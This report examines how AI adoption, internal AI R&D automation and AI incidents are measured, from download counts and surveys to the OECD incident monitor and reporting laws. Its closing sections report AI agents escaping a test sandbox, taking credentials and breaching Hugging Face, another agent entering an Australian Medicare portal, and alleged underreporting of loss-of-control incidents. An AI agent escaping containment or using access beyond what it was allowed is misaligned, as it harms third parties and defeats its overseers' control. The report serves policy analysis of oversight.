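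Lambert and Brand cover only about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, but their data run to March 2026. They run the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models, so evidence of a Chinese lead helps their case. By their count, European models led in early 2024 because of the French company Mistral, and American models overtook them after Meta released Llama 3. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

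It is less certain how large China's lead in downloads is than that China leads. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the figures they got from Hugging Face for the period up to July 2025, but not from the public counts they have collected daily since then. China's lead has grown from 23 million to 428 million downloads in the daily counts. Some of that growth could be automated traffic, because Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, reported spikes of more than 10 million downloads for a single Qwen model in October 2025.

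Most of China's lead also comes from one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and without them China would have had about 210 million, far fewer than the United States. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. China's total therefore depends heavily on Alibaba's decision to keep publishing small models, which limits its use as a measure of the country's AI industry.

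Both studies assign a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. Neither shows where the people downloading it are, so a rise in Qwen downloads could come from Chinese programmers, American start-ups or testing systems in rented data centres.

### Four counts, four leaders

The ranking of developers depends on which models a count includes. CAISI published a chart of cumulative downloads in September 2025, and Lambert and Brand explained why it differed from theirs. Combined with the results of the two studies, it gives four different leaders on the same hub:

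| Count | Models included | First place |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's chart, 2025 | Includes models older than ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2020–2025 | All types, during their first year | Google |
| Longpre and colleagues, August 2024 to August 2025 | All types created in that year | lmstudio-community |
| Lambert and Brand, to March 2026 | Main language models since ChatGPT | Alibaba (Qwen) |

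OpenAI came first in CAISI's chart because of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is far too weak to compete with current language models. Google's downloads come largely from older models that sort or compare text and images rather than generate them. The group lmstudio-community leads the third count because it is credited with compressed versions of other developers' models. Lambert and Brand exclude these versions.

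The counts also differ on which of the two largest Chinese developers has more downloads. Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6%. Lambert and Brand found 942 million downloads for Qwen in March 2026 and 128 million for DeepSeek in January. The most likely reason is that Longpre and colleagues counted each user once a day. Small Qwen models are quick to load and often appear in automated tests, so removing repeated requests should reduce Qwen's count much more than DeepSeek's. Lambert and Brand's figures also run seven months longer, and Qwen grew quickly in that time.

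Lambert and Brand suggest a partial remedy, the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model only with others of similar size:

RAM = the model's downloads t days after release / the downloads of the tenth most popular model of its size at the same age

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had about 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, when the tenth most popular model of its size had 500,000, so its RAM, the ratio of the two, was 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. American models look much stronger by this measure than by total downloads. However, RAM is calculated from raw downloads, so it corrects for model size but not for repeated requests or for deployments that download a model only once.

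### Derived models and tokens

Counting derived models avoids some of the problems with downloads, because someone who has trained and published a new version of a model has probably done more with the original than a testing system that downloaded it. Developers often fine-tune an open-weight model for a language, an industry or a particular task. If they upload the result, they can name the parent model in a label on its page, and researchers can use these labels to draw a family tree.

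Lambert and Brand count a derived model only if it has more than five downloads, and they leave out compressed copies. The share of new derived models based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share based on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Spam distorted the figures for June 2024 despite the filter. The count also misses models that companies adapt and keep private, which may account for many of the most important commercial uses.

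Government bodies have begun to quote these numbers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen as evidence of Qwen's reach and makes this a key finding. The figure counts uploads, and many uploaded models have hardly any users.

Routing services provide the most direct public evidence of use. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many models and records how many tokens each one processes, so its data can capture use of a model that a company downloaded only once. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model accounted for 27.2% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, though it was not comparably prominent in download figures. In the same data, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months.

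That 72.7% measures something different from the 30% reported a month earlier in Shah (2025), *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, which covered a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The 30% is a share of the usage of all models on OpenRouter, including closed ones such as GPT-5, while Lambert and Brand's figure covers only the ten most used open models each month. Neither is a share of global usage, because both describe the customers of one company.

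Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because it covers a limited range of models and users and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand in effect reply that OpenRouter's data shows the same trend as downloads and derived models. This agreement makes the shift towards Chinese models more credible, since OpenRouter's records don't come from Hugging Face. But it doesn't make the 72.7% a good estimate for anyone outside OpenRouter, such as companies that run models on their own servers or buy access directly from Alibaba.

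### How CAISI used the figures

CAISI's tasks include assessing how widely people adopt foreign AI. NIST summarised its September 2025 evaluation as showing that DeepSeek trailed American models in both adoption and performance. DeepSeek downloads rose nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold. The starting point was low, since CAISI attributes the growth to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025.

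CAISI also counted queries and modified versions of models. DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models outnumbered those of the major American developers combined. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that DeepSeek trailed in adoption if the comparison is with open-weight American models. The claim is more plausible if it includes closed models, but those can't be downloaded, so neither download counts nor a chart that OpenAI leads because of GPT-2 can settle it.

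In December 2025, CAISI made a better comparison by using models of the same age. One month after release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at that point, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI concluded that the model had not been widely adopted. The comparison with R1 is fairly sound because both models are very large, but the one with gpt-oss is weaker because gpt-oss comes in much smaller sizes that more people can run. On Lambert and Brand's RAM metric, which adjusts for model size, Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads stayed close to those of the tenth most popular model in its size class.

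CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave no adoption figures.

### Nvidia's purchase of the hub

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the deal still needed regulators' approval. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia chips. His announcement doesn't mention download records or researchers' access to them.

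For each model, Hugging Face publishes only the number of downloads in the past 30 days and the all-time total. Publishers can export daily counts for their own models, but these include repeated downloads by the same user. Hugging Face sells figures on unique downloaders as an extra to its largest customers. Both major studies needed more data than the public can see. Longpre and colleagues used internal logs, and Lambert and Brand obtained their download history up to July 2025 from Hugging Face.

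If Nvidia ended such cooperation, Lambert and Brand could keep collecting data daily for as long as the counts remained public. Researchers could no longer count each user only once, a method that makes a large difference to the ranking of Qwen and DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues already note that their public dashboard is less precise than their study for this reason. They published their weekly history, so a policy change would affect future data more than past data.

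Nvidia would also own the platform that counts downloads of both its own models and its competitors' models. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* lists it among the platform's largest contributors. One of its models, Nemotron 3 Super, has one of the highest RAM scores in its size class. Nothing suggests that Nvidia would alter the figures, and it has less need to than a small developer seeking investors. But it could change which requests count as downloads, and outsiders would struggle to tell a technical correction from a change that favoured its own models.

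The new ownership could distort the figures even if Nvidia changed nothing. If Chinese developers became reluctant to depend on an American chip company and moved their models to ModelScope, the hub's download counts for Chinese models would fall even though people were using those models as much as before. Researchers could check for this by collecting download counts from both hubs, although the two may not count downloads in the same way.

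## Measuring who uses AI and for what

Download counts don't show who uses a model or for what, and they leave out closed models. To learn how far AI has spread through its economy, a government depends on surveys and on AI companies' records of their customers. These sources give very different figures, partly because "adoption" can mean that a firm reports using AI, that a person uses it regularly, or that someone does a particular task with it. If one employee of a 100-person law firm drafts a letter with a chatbot every other week, the firm may count as an adopter, but only 1% of its workers use AI and hardly any of its tasks involve it.

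### A new question nearly doubled the number of firms using AI

The main official source on AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample of 1.2 million businesses is divided into six groups of 200,000, which take turns answering, one every two weeks. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), about 20,000 businesses, or one in ten of those surveyed, responded to each round in late 2025.

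Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. By that definition, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington. In November, the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, so a firm that used AI only for marketing or accounting could now answer yes, and the share jumped to 17.3%.

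Nearly all of the seven-point jump came from the new wording. Under the old question, the share had grown by 3.9 percentage points in a year, a rate that would have added less than one point in two months.

Officials can't make the old figures comparable with the new ones by multiplying them by a constant, because the new wording affected industries differently. Allen reports that the rate for manufacturing rose by 7.5 points, from about 5% to 12%, and the rate for professional services by 10.6 points, from about 23% to 33%. Multiplying every old figure by 1.7 would make professional services look too high and manufacturing too low. A statistical office can avoid this problem by asking half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months.

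Figures collected since the change are comparable with each other and show slow growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did.

### From firms to workers

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce. The share of firms that use AI can therefore differ greatly from the share of workers whose employer uses it. Allen compares the Census survey with two others. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals whether they use generative AI. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asks executives about their firms and weights the answers by number of employees, so a firm with 1,000 staff counts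 as much as 100 firms with ten each.

| Survey, late 2025 | What the figure means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census survey, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% |

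Allen thinks that differences in weighting and in the firms sampled probably explain a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting the Census answers by employment gives the 32% in the table, from the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). That closes only 14 of the 60 points, which suggests that these differences explain less than he thinks.

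Allen lists other possible causes. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI, and Census respondents may think that only substantial use counts. Another 10% to 11% of the Census sample didn't know whether their firm used AI, but even if all of those firms did, the unweighted share would stay below 30%. Allen recommends treating the 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI at work. It is much too high as an estimate of the share who use it.

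Daily use matters more than occasional use for effects on jobs, but surveys disagree about how common it is. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that 50% used AI at work and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 22% between two surveys four months apart. Differences in timing, question wording and the people on each panel could all contribute to the gap.

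Differences in survey coverage also complicate comparisons between countries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys businesses with at least ten employees, so its adoption rates would be higher than the Census Bureau's even if European and American firms behaved identically. Anyone comparing countries in the OECD's tables, which compile national figures of this kind, has to check which firms each survey covered.

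### Independent polls

Epoch AI runs polls on AI use with the research company Ipsos. The October 2026 wave, described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), covered 2,015 American adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling postal addresses. People can't volunteer for the panel, which keeps enthusiasts from signing up. The questionnaire listed an invented AI service to catch inattentive respondents, and nobody chose it.

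A poll of this size is accurate for common behaviour but much less informative about small changes. Half of adults had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), and the 90% interval for such a figure is about two points either way. Epoch AI found that the share of adults using Claude rose from 3.0% in March 2026 to 4.3% in the last of three polls in March and April, but the intervals (2.4–3.6% and 3.4–5.4%) overlap slightly.

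Claude was the only service with a statistically significant upward trend, and it narrowly passed the test. If Epoch AI had tested ten services whose use had not changed, there would have been about a 40% chance of at least one passing by luck. The rise is still plausible, because data from the payments company Ramp also show Anthropic gaining customers in the first half of 2026.

In October, Epoch AI began a monthly poll with fixed questions, changing some of its earlier wording. The poll now asks about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and the scale for days of use stops at "5 or more days". Stewart reported just before the new wave that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, but because the wording changed, the new answers can't simply be added to that trend. Epoch AI (2025) also published polls that a different company ran, and those polls represented registered voters rather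 than all adults.

Epoch AI's ChatGPT Usage explorer uses metadata from 8.3 million messages. Metadata normally records facts such as when someone sent a message, not its content, so it is better evidence of how often people use ChatGPT than of what they use it for. The number of messages matters less than how many people sent them and how Epoch AI found those people, because 10,000 messages from one person show only that person's habits.

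### What companies learn from their own logs

AI companies can see how customers use their products, which is more reliable than asking people to remember. There are too many conversations for staff to read, so the companies use models to sort them. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, OpenAI drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations for a study with academic economists. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* explains that software removed personal information, models classified the messages without any human reading them, and researchers could get results only for groups of users. Practical guidance and writing each accounted for about 28% of the messages, and requests for information for 21%.

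OpenAI now regularly publishes data on who uses its AI and for what. *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing. A question about how mortgages work is asking, a request for a letter to the bank is doing, and a complaint about debt is expressing. Many messages combine these, so the totals depend on how the classifier labels them. OpenAI relies on users to state their age and infers gender from first names, leaving out names that aren't typically masculine or feminine.

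The larger problem is that *Signals* covers only individual accounts. It excludes companies' accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it underrepresents business use, as OpenAI acknowledges. According to Understanding AI (2026), Codex accounted for 63.3% of the tokens used by OpenAI's enterprise users in July 2026, although only 17.3% of them used it. The average Codex user used about ten times as many tokens for coding as the average enterprise user did for other work.

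Leaving out company accounts can also create false trends. PPC Land reports that the share of consumer messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% between June 2024 and June 2025. Some of that rise may be real, but the share also rises when an employer buys company accounts for staff who had been using their own, because their work messages disappear from the sample even if they use AI exactly as before.

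Anthropic's Economic Index covers conversations on Claude.ai, mostly from consumers, and requests through Anthropic's own API, mostly from businesses. Its results partly reflect who chooses Claude. In the first edition, 37.2% of queries were about computing and mathematics, and Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) noted that this could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. In Epoch AI's polls, about 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week, while half used some AI service, so the index's consumer data covers fewer than a tenth of American AI users.

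The same bias affects Anthropic's comparison of countries, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In one Anthropic report, Singapore scored 4.6 and India 0.27. Indians probably use AI less per person than Singaporeans, but a country where most people preferred ChatGPT would also score low. Microsoft's diffusion reports use data on its own products to estimate the share of each country's population that uses AI, adjusting for the devices people own and their internet access. Those adjustments matter most where people mainly go online by phone, because Microsoft has less data on their activity.

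Anthropic also separates automation, in which a user hands a task to Claude, from augmentation, in which the two work on it together. Augmentation led by 57% to 43% in the first edition. Automation later overtook it on Claude.ai, and by November 2025 Anthropic reported that augmentation was ahead again. A labour ministry that took the first reversal as a sign that AI was starting to replace workers would have had to withdraw that conclusion one report later.

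Outsiders can't check how well a model classifies private conversations, but companies sometimes can. Anthropic compared a model's labels for sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, with automatic records of whether code had changed. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This doesn't show how many coding sessions the model put in other categories, and there are no similar records for conversations about medical worries.

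Payment records provide a check that doesn't depend on AI companies. Ramp publishes the share of its business customers that pay for AI services. Of the 85,000 customers covered, 45% pay for Anthropic's. That is more than twice the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used any AI, so Ramp's customers are not typical, and the trend is more informative than the level. But counting adopters misses growth in spending by existing customers. The share paying Anthropic has barely grown since July 2026, yet customers who paid it in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later, according to Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing.

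### Use inside AI companies

Governments have a particular reason to measure how much AI companies use their own models for research. If models do much of the work of developing new models, progress could speed up faster than outsiders can see. The companies hold nearly all the evidence and choose how to measure this use.

The simplest figure is the share of code that models write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. A long file of routine tests adds more to this share than a one-line fix that took a day to find. Writing code is also only part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and Claude reduced that to zero, the project would still take 60% as long as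 before.

Companies can survey their staff to estimate AI's overall effect on their work. In Anthropic's survey, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tries to measure the work itself. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 tasks in AI research and rates how far current models automate each one:

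| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
| 1 | Marginal | AI occasionally looks something up or polishes text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts, and a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of a task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves |
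| 5 | Autonomous | AI works with little or no human involvement |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude led, though some press reports presented it as a separate figure for collaboration.

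The result depends heavily on the boundary between levels 3 and 4, because about two-thirds of the work is at level 3. If a different reading moved a quarter of that work to level 4, the headline figure would be about 42%. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal documents, so a newer model might rate the same work differently. Anthropic also has a stake in the result, since a high figure supports its case for coordinated limits on AI development and may impress investors.

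A rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to come from small rating errors, so Claude's role has almost certainly grown. The 26% figure doesn't mean that AI research is 26% automated, because people still supervise everything at level 4. Stewart reports that results from Epoch AI's new InnovationEval benchmark show that frontier models can't yet automate AI research.

Other figures in Anthropic's release would be easier for officials to verify, because they are counts of events in the company's systems. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August, and automatic checks blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. Inspectors with access to the logs could repeat those counts. They could also recalculate Anthropic's figure that 6% of research compute went to safety work in one week in July, but they would have to accept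 or replace its definition of safety work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

To check the automation index, outsiders would need to rate a random sample of the same work records and compare the results. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The public may see little of what these evaluators see, as an early case shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. METR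 was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have settled the matter.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a range of measures, partly for policymakers who are drafting reporting rules, and notes that companies might share the sensitive ones only with governments or auditors. One proposed measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. A rising share may mean that machines are taking over work from people, but the share would also rise if the company bought more chips to train larger models. Officials could estimate it from financial records without reading employees' messages.

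## Counting AI incidents and hazards

Surveys of AI use don't show how often AI does harm. Governments learn about harm mainly from the press, mandatory company reports, and victims who speak up.

### What counts as an incident

An OECD expert group agreed on definitions in 2024, which appear in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

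- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. A serious incident involves a graver form of the same harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The most severe category is what techUK, a British trade association, lists as an "AI disaster". Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. That is a hazard if a nurse notices the error, an incident if the patient falls ill and a serious incident if the patient dies.

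The word "plausibly" makes the definition of a hazard very broad, because almost any use of AI could eventually lead to harm.

### How a news story becomes an entry

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds cases in the news automatically. The company Event Registry collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes the events that have AI-related tags, such as "generative AI" or "self-driving car", which number about 1,000 a day.

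According to the OECD, a small language model (GPT-4o mini) then discards events that seem unrelated to any harm, and a larger one (GPT-4o) uses a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models repeat this for every article about the event, and the most common label is used. For example, if the summary suggests an incident but two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard.

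Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and fill in details such as the country and type of harm. To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The monitor then publishes the result. The OECD doesn't independently verify the news reports.

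The software adds articles to an event for only four days. It is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event, so it can count a case twice if the case returns to the news after three months.

### From 92 cases a month to 324

Media-reported incidents and hazards rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, an increase of about 52% a year. The OECD's description gives two daily rates, about 10 cases and 30 cases. The first fits the 2025 figure, but the second would mean about 900 cases a month.

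Much of the increase probably comes from the growth of AI news. According to the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The number of cases can still rise when the share falls. If 1% of 9,200 AI events in a month were incidents or hazards, there would be 92 cases. If the share then fell to 0.8% while the number of events grew to 40,500, there would be 324.

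The share of AI news that reports incidents or hazards can fall without AI becoming safer, because coverage of product launches and stock offerings adds to the total. Road safety officials divide deaths by the distance people drive. The equivalent for AI would be harm per use, but companies hold most records of use.

The monitor's method also changed during the period. It used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024, and in 2025 the OECD was still reclassifying earlier cases with language models. Any cases not yet reclassified would make the comparison with 2022 less reliable.

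Every entry counts as one case, whatever its size. The list for 9 and 10 November 2026 includes a case in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered, and a breach that exposed data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single entry covering growth of nearly 900% in the volume of deepfakes worldwide.

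The first 20 entries for those two November days comprise 13 incidents and 7 hazards. All seven hazards are warnings, forecasts or policy disputes, and none describes an AI system that nearly caused harm, so a government would learn little about near misses from them. One is a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and another is Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components. A police warning from Hyderabad counts as a hazard because no harm had occurred, although its summary mentions significant financial fraud.

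The monitor measures media coverage, so it is better evidence of which subjects are attracting attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the cases into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage while others fluctuate or decline.

### The engineers with the hard drives

The monitor also lists the case of the Chinese engineers who carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives and rented Nvidia chips there. The OECD's entry, *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, labels the case a hazard, but the model gave that label to only four of the entry's eight articles. It labelled two others as incidents and two as "complementary information", a category for background and follow-up news. One of the last two is a Heritage Foundation commentary on AI competition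 with China.

The two "incident" labels are based on the idea that the engineers broke the law. However, the OECD's definition covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, whereas export controls protect national security. Export controls also didn't clearly cover renting at the time.

The case for calling it a hazard is stronger but still weak. The model's stated reason was that the training could undermine national security or give China restricted AI capabilities. Neither is on the OECD's list, so the training would lead to a listed harm only if someone then used the resulting model to injure people or disrupt infrastructure. That could happen, but it could equally happen with a model trained in California, and nobody lists every large training run as a hazard.

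The case is therefore neither an incident nor a hazard under the OECD's definitions, yet the monitor counts it the same as a fatal accident. It is useful evidence about China's access to compute and belongs in an estimate of rented chips.

### Human editors

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people instead of software. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs to one already in the database. Editors can recognise an old case when it is reported again months later, and they can reject a forecast about jobs. But the number of entries depends partly on how many reports people submit and how much time the editors have.

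Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. The 50% growth rate is close to the OECD monitor's 52%, but this doesn't confirm that harm is growing that fast, because both collections depend on what newspapers choose to report.

Court documents give a rare indication of how many AI incidents the public doesn't hear about. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the security of its tests. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. If that is right, the public knew of about a third at most. The allegations are unproven, and many of the incidents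 may have harmed nobody. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

### Reports that companies must file

Legal reporting duties could reveal cases that never reach the press, though their deadlines and definitions differ.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
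| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or a public safety authority in urgent cases |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | The state |

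The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is similar to the OECD's and includes deaths, serious harm to health and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, once the EU's postponed rules for these systems apply.

California's law sets a much higher bar for reporting. According to National Law Review, "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk means 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. A company whose AI agent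 steals a hospital's records may therefore not have to report the theft.

According to the legal text on CounselStack, a report must include the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the portal, which also accepts confidential reports from the public.

The public doesn't know what incident reports companies have filed in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027, according to the law firm Kilpatrick (2025). The EU AI Act makes reports to the EU AI Office confidential too, and New York has not yet begun collecting reports. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents outside researchers from using the reports to check incident counts based on media coverage.

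California is considering a wider reporting duty. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In a September order, he had asked how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". If the complaint's figure is right, one company might have had to send Cal OES more than 80 reports under such a rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices that will shape California's system for years.

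### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet during tests, and an internal team notices |
| 9 July | First known action in the attack |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
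| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by autonomous AI agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and acted within about two and a half days of the agents' entry. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the July dates up to the 13th. OpenAI took another week to connect the two events. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), it did so only after it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

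OpenAI had noticed the underlying problem much earlier. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the agents also began finding Hugging Face credentials around the end of May, though OpenAI believes this was unrelated to the later breach. The company admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

The OECD's monitor processes events one to four days after they happen, so it could have listed the attack between 17 and 20 July, possibly before OpenAI knew that its own agents were the attackers. But it could have done so only because Hugging Face chose to make the attack public, and the first entry could not have named OpenAI.

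California's AI safety law would not have helped. The state said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Even if it had, the report would not have been due until 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI's discovery on 20 July and two weeks after its public statement.

A rule that covered the escape in May would have worked much better. It would have required a report by 10 June, 15 days after 26 May and 29 days before the first known action against Hugging Face. OpenAI now supports a rule of this kind. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Reaching the internet might not qualify by itself,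 but finding another company's credentials probably would. Officials would still have had to understand the report and act on it within a month.

Automatic monitoring inside OpenAI could have been faster than any report. In its technical report (2026), OpenAI concludes in hindsight that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it had switched them off to see what the agents could do. Staff also have to act on what the monitoring detects. California's complaint alleges that when another agent escaped on 20 September, OpenAI's systems detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened.

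Victims can struggle to investigate such attacks. Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, according to The Record.

### The Australian portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government heard about it in September, at least nine weeks later, so its own monitoring had evidently missed it. The government most likely heard about it from OpenAI, which after the July breach examined its agents' earlier behaviour.

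A media monitor couldn't have caught this case in June because the press had not yet reported it. The OECD's monitor dates the incident to 10 November, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator, although the breach happened five months earlier. If press reports in September also produced an entry, the monitor has counted one breach twice.

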